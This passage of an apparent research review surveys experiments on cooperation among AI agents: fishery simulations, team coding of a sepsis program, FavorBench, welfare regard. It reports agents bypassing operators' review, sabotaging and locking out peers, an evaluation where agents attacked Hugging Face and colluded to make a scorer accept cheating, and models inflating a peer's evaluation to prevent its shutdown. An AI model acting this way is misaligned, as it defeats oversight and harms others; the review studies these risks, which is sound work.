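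Enforcement also did not stop agents from trying to overfish. Selfish agents tried in 28 per cent of rounds with enforced contracts and 39 per cent with unenforced ones. In a small follow-up, selfish Grok agents broke a fixed 3-ton limit 51 per cent of the time when they believed someone would enforce it and 85 per cent of the time when they did not. Since the sustainable catch is 10 tons, many of these violations may have done no harm.

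### One selfish agent among prosocial ones

Prosociality does well in these comparisons partly because every agent in the best group is prosocial. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can cause a collapse. Suppose four agents keep catching 10 tons each while a fifth takes 20. The lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, which the five agents then catch. The selfish agent catches far less than it would have if it had held back all year, but about twice as much as any other agent.

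Prosocial agents could save the lake by fishing less, but then the selfish agent exploits them. If the selfish agent takes 30 tons a month and the others cut back to 5 each, the monthly total stays at 50. After a year, the selfish agent has 360 tons and the others have 60 each. An agent that maximises only the group's total would accept this, because W is still 600.

In earlier GovSim experiments, the outcome depended on which agents were in the group. When Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 per cent, though in one run the others persuaded the newcomer to fish less. Curvo and colleagues instead mixed different models. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents grouped with one GPT-4o-mini agent always kept the lake from collapsing, and usually persuaded that agent to catch less after the first month. With two GPT-4o-mini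 agents, only one of three runs lasted the year, and with three, the lake collapsed in the first month of every run.

A prosocial agent therefore needs a way to find out whom it is dealing with. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's code before cooperating. This would be simple in their experiments, because prosociality was a line in the prompt. But an owner could change that line after the inspection, and a disposition that comes from training would be much harder to verify.

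Rules can also protect prosocial agents without anyone having to inspect the agents. Ng and Shen cite RepuNet, a system that lets agents cut their links to defectors, in which cooperation in public goods games rose from 19 to 85 per cent. Ng and Shen also take Huang's theorem as a reason to test rules together with incentives for each agent to cooperate. This reading seems better than treating the theorem as a case for replacing rules with kind agents, and it is compatible with the argument that institutions should come first.

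### Does cooperation have to be designed in?

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a position paper from June 2026, gives a different reason why better rules or more capable models may not be enough. It uses "cooperation" more broadly than the rest of this report, to mean the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. Developers usually train and test AI on data that does not react to the system. After release, people, organisations and other AI systems do react, so the patterns the system learned to exploit may disappear.

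For example, suppose competing AI agents make extra restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, pricing software treats the false bookings as real demand, and tables stay empty in restaurants that appear full, even though every system does its own job well. A more capable system could make this worse, because the more it exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change their behaviour.

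*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* argues that competition will not necessarily eliminate uncooperative systems, because selection favours cooperation only when partners can recognise each other, meet repeatedly and respond to bad behaviour. AI agents may not meet these conditions, since they can be anonymous and their owners can retrain them. The argument is consistent with CoopEval, where selection favoured cooperation only with a mechanism in place.

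Another reply is that a sufficiently capable AI could predict how everyone would react. The paper responds that releasing such a system creates situations with no precedent, and that people may change their behaviour because of the prediction. Even a correct prediction would not give the system legitimate authority to decide for others, however capable it was.

The paper recommends testing AI against partners that adapt, designing institutions together with the agents, and preserving people's ability to make their own decisions. These proposals do not favour a fixed λ over a fixed set of rules. An agent can follow a good specification perfectly and still contribute to a bad outcome once others adapt to it. The argument is mostly conceptual, and the paper does not test whether agents designed this way cooperate better.

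### Agents that rewrite their own laws

If fixed rules fail when circumstances change, agents might do better by revising them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested this in another version of the fishery. Five agents could propose laws, written as short Python programs, that could change catch limits, move savings between members or remove a member from the group. Software tested each proposal and showed its immediate effects before the agents voted. Each agent needed 7 tons a month and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings could not cover this.

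When fish were plentiful, the ability to make laws raised the share of groups that lasted 12 months without anyone starving from 52.5 to 75 per cent, though this difference could be due to chance after a correction for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity fell to 56 tons, which could sustain a catch of only 28 tons, enough for four agents. One of 40 groups with lawmaking avoided starvation, and no group without it did.

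The agents often proposed laws that would have removed members but rarely passed them. Across all versions of the fishery, laws whose preview named someone for removal made up 17 per cent of proposals, and fewer than 2 per cent of these passed. Many would also have removed too many members. In the harshest version, 91 of 118 such laws would have removed at least two at once.

Rehm connects these failures to the proof that rules cannot anticipate everything. But the agents wrote the necessary law and voted it down, so even a complete contract language would not have solved this problem.

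The votes depended heavily on how the choice appeared. Rehm took one removal law from an earlier run and changed when it would take effect. The law won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the member it would remove immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen in a later crisis and the preview named nobody. Showing voters the full code did not close this gap. Most voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had noticed it.

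A sentence in the prompt about the agent's goals could have an even larger effect. Under a different removal law and severe scarcity, agents voted for their own removal 34 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, while adding one that told them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. Across all levels of scarcity, the sentence about duty raised support for an agent's own removal by 36 percentage points, but support for removing someone else by only 6.

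Two other changes each raised the number of groups that survived without starvation to 11 of 40. When agents could reason at length before proposing and voting, all 11 successful groups reduced their membership. When the group started with a shared treasury of 100 units, 10 of the 11 kept all five members. At the lake's lowest capacity, the group was 7 tons short each month, so the treasury could have covered the shortfall for 14 months if the agents had passed a law to share it.

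## Teams of agents at work: neglected problems and misplaced favours

Every agent in Rehm's fishery knew that it shared a lake with four others. When agents write software, book appointments or run experiments, each usually has its own task, and a problem that is not part of any agent's task may go unfixed. Experiments published between August and November 2026 found that cooperation can fail in two opposite ways. Agents in a team often ignored problems that a single agent would have fixed. Agents with separate tasks also helped each other bypass their operators' safeguards, which sometimes damaged other people's work.

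### Problems that belong to nobody

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine copies of the same model. One copy was the project manager and divided the work into eight parts. The other eight were coders that could not talk to each other. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but a missed case is fatal.

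The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keeps the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test's 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching the required 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while a program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 people and so would miss at least half the cases. The agents had to decide how to trade lives against money, and Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as the standard for the team.

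With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But on another job, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the others. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different job.

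Srinivasan and colleagues propose diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, meaning that each member of a group does less about a problem because someone else could deal with it. To measure it, they had a language model read the transcripts of every run and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any noticed harm to patients, and whether an agent that noticed the harm tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams.

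They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team these three behaviours explain. The table gives the advantage in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the models.

| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage left after allowing for the three behaviours | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
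| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. It did not lead agents to test more or to find more problems, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious. Only the lead and document together reliably brought teams up to the single agent's level on the sepsis job. On the recommender, Opus 4.6 teams with both still fell 8 points short. The lead alone was less consistent, and the document alone had a modest effect. Group chat helped two of the models somewhat but was not reliable.

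Reviewing each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close it either. This fits the proposed explanation, because an instruction to all eight still lets each one leave the problem to another.

The evidence for that explanation is weaker outside the sepsis job. On the recommender, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In a third set of tests, teams wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with practices such as predatory lending. Opus 4.1 teams wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single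 agent, and an independent ethics lead reversed this, but the gap was smaller with most newer models. All the models were Anthropic's.

### One agent for each user

The coders all worked for the same client, but in *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different user and draw on a shared resource. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's requests. The table shows results for two of the five models.

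| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

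In a fourth environment, where users shared a food order or a booking, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Agents in the computing-budget teams often did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66 to 10 per cent with Sonnet 5, although the larger teams also faced different scenarios. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank a colleague's jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so leaving colleagues' jobs alone may have lowered the group's total. Adding a lead with no jobs of its own and an instruction to maximise total value raised the scores of Claude teams of four and eight above the coordinator's.

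At the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but did not act on it. In half the scenarios, the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in these scenarios, at least one agent knew all the facts 80 per cent of the time. With four of the five models, teams did as well or better when agents could not message each other. Clearer instructions helped far more. The most effective set told agents to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from any caller and to finish the booking before ending the call. It raised Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, higher than the coordinator's rate, though the coordinator did not have these instructions.

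The group orders failed for a different reason. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message reached it. Giving one lead the sole right to place the order rescued 47 per cent of failed Opus 5 runs, hardly more than the 46 per cent that succeeded when Paliskara and colleagues reran them unchanged. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73 per cent. A lead evidently helps when nobody is setting priorities, but a lead that hasn't read the user's request can't follow it.

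### Identical agents and incompatible orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes failures that arise because copies of a model tend to make similar choices. When 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for space in a job queue all flooded it, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Agents selling the same product also fixed prices, much like the firms in the Cournot market.

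Groups also failed to use all that their members knew. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time.

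The most hostile behaviour came from agents with incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to each convert the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them and began sabotaging each other. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting out the others or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the rest.

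A truce between agents is not always what their users want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a speed contest between the languages. The losers then gave up their assigned task, though no user had agreed to the contest. Anthropic suggests that agents should sometimes stop and ask a person, and the agents did so in many of the truces.

### Favours that bypass review

Agents can also put a colleague's needs ahead of their operator's procedures when there is no conflict to settle. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) measures this with a test called FavorBench. Two copies of a model work on the same software, and each can edit only the files it owns. One needs changes to the other's files and is supposed to request them from a reviewer. The reviewer is available for the first two tasks and unavailable for the next ten.

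The owner of a file can still edit it without review, so the owner can make the change a colleague needs. Choudhury and colleagues call this a favour. They never told the owner to help or rewarded it for helping. The owner could not expect a favour in return, because the agents kept the same roles throughout a run. On some tasks, called traps, the obvious change breaks a service that belongs to an absent team, although a safe change would help the colleague just as much.

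The table shows the results when the first two tasks were not traps. A favour counts as unrequested if the colleague had asked only the reviewer. The last column comes from a version of CooperBench, a benchmark that uses real open-source projects.

| Model | Tasks with a favour | Unrequested favours | Harmful favours on trap tasks | Tasks with a favour, CooperBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70% | 45% | 50% | 56% |
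| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 60% | 89% | 70% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43% | 28% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% | 22% | 0% | 89% |

Claude did the fewest favours in FavorBench, and none caused harm. But it did the most in CooperBench, where the researchers did not measure harm to others. Experience with the reviewer made some of the other models more careful. When the first two tasks were traps, the harmful share of favours fell from 50 to 25 per cent for GPT and from 75 to 43 per cent for Gemini.

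Choudhury and colleagues then tried several remedies with GPT alone. Without them, it did a favour on 86 per cent of tasks. A rule that agents must send requests only to the reviewer lowered this to 61 per cent. The agents obeyed the rule, but file owners saw the requests in a shared channel and acted on them uninvited, and the harmful share stayed at 44 per cent. Removing the channel cut favours to 20 per cent. A rule that agents may edit only what their own task requires eliminated favours.

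In the experiment the reviewer never came back, so obeying that rule also left the other agent almost no way to finish its work. An organisation with a second reviewer would face a less severe trade-off. Other remedies were meant to make favours safer instead of stopping them. The table covers trap tasks only, and its last column is the product of the first two.

| Remedy | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours | Tasks with a harmful favour |
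|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty for harming the absent team | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| After a failure, a list of the edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| After a failure, the exact edit that caused it | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The penalty and the most precise feedback prevented about the same amount of harm. But the penalty worked partly by discouraging help, whereas agents with feedback helped more often and more safely. Neither makes favours safe, since roughly one trap task in six still ended in harm.

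GPT also did fewer favours when it had fewer turns for its own task. The owner normally had 15 turns for each task. With 8 turns, GPT did favours on 43 per cent of tasks, and with 4 turns it did none. It could still have helped with 4 turns, because it did favours on 87 per cent of tasks when instructed to. In the terms of the opening section, this looks like a small prosociality weight, or a habit of helping that stops when the agent's own task needs the time.

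### Regard for other models

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested more directly whether models act as if other models' welfare mattered. The paper defines welfare regard as a tendency to consider what is good or bad for another model for that model's own sake, which is close to what this report calls being prosocial. The tests can measure only apparent regard, because a language model that comforts another might be concerned about it, imitating human manners, or treating the other's work as part of its own job. Yoshida and Man, by contrast, knew why their agents shared food, because they had built the partner's distress into the reward. The tests also leave open whether models have any welfare to protect.

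The researchers, working at Anthropic, tested five models in seven settings. In one, the model manages another agent that receives abusive comments on its code. In another, it fills a shared computing queue and can give up places to a newcomer. In a third, it reads messages from an agent struggling with a proof, and in a fourth, it is asked to design an experiment that might distress the model under study. On average across the seven settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 27 to 32 per cent for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3.

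The average obscures large differences between models in the kinds of help they gave. Grok almost never comforted another agent, yet it gave up its own place in the queue more often than any other model. Claude was generous with comfort but less so with resources. Support also varied with the model's role. Taken together, Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted an agent they were managing 43 per cent of the time but supported a struggling peer only 14 per cent of the time.

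Two results are what one would expect from real concern. In one test, Claude had to choose between continuing its own task and helping a peer. It kept working when the peer expressed moderate distress or less, but nearly always helped when the distress was high. In the other, Claude could step in to stop one agent from abusing another. It always did so when this would leave fewer than three other conversations unreviewed, and did so less often as that number rose.

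Other results suggest that the regard is shallow. Claude and Gemini treated models of their own family better than others, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. Claude favoured its own family's name even when the label was false. It gave resources to a GPT-5.5 agent labelled as Opus 4.8 in 51 per cent of cases, but to an Opus 4.8 agent labelled as GPT-5.5 in only 15 per cent. It usually explained these choices by citing efficiency or the need to focus on its task, without mentioning the name. An agent could therefore get Claude's help by using the right name, or by sounding desperate, since the distress in these tests was only a scripted message. Some agents did try deception to get places in the queue, though the models they targeted generally detected it.

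### Cooperation against the operators' wishes

The most serious known case of agents helping each other happened outside any study of cooperation. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, agents were working on separate tasks in separate environments. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, reports that about 1,200 of them came to share an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and agents worked together for days to get the evaluation's scorer to accept cheating. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, prepared during six days at OpenAI.

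METR found that some agents risked their own scores to test ideas for the group, and it attributed agents' participation to "a general inclination to help their peers". i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) recounts one of METR's cases, in which an agent doubted whether an experiment was worth the rest of its running time, since doing it would effectively end its run. Other agents kept encouraging it until it went ahead.

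By this report's definition, that agent cooperated, because it accepted a loss so that the group could gain. Sociologist Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University offers three hypotheses about why. The agent's training may have made it so agreeable that it gave in to pressure, taught it self-sacrifice through examples in human writing, or rewarded agents for a group's success. Cassel and colleagues add that the agents may have identified with the whole group, in which case the sacrifice was not for anyone else's sake. They consider it unclear whether concern for other agents' welfare played any part.

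### Would kinder agents do better?

The effect of an agent's kindness depends on whom it covers. On a trap task in FavorBench, the safe change and the harmful one help the colleague equally. Suppose both take the same effort and the agent maximises u + λW. If W includes the absent team and the agent knows about the harm, any λ above 0 makes the safe change better. If W includes only the two agents, both changes score the same whatever the value of λ. Training agents to care more about each other could therefore produce more favours without making them safer. This also explains why feedback helped, since the agents learned from it about people they had not considered.

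Mutual regard could also weaken supervision. Developers often use one model to check another, and rely on monitoring, retraining and shutdown to control models. An agent that sees these as harms to a fellow agent has a reason to shield it. Cassel and colleagues cite *Peer Preservation* (2026), in which all eight leading models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, for example by inflating its evaluation. In their own experiments, they saw no model secretly sabotage research on other models, and nobody has yet shown that welfare regard leads to collusion. But a monitor that favours its own model family is an obvious risk, which a developer can reduce by hiding the name of the model under review or by using a monitor from another company.

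Consideration between agents would have spared the three agents converting the same program a long fight, and it may protect users whose agents share a budget with more aggressive ones. It would have done little for the sepsis patients, because the coders were not unkind to each other and had no conflict of interest. Those teams instead needed an agent whose job included the whole program, since the same models generally protected more of the patients when working alone.
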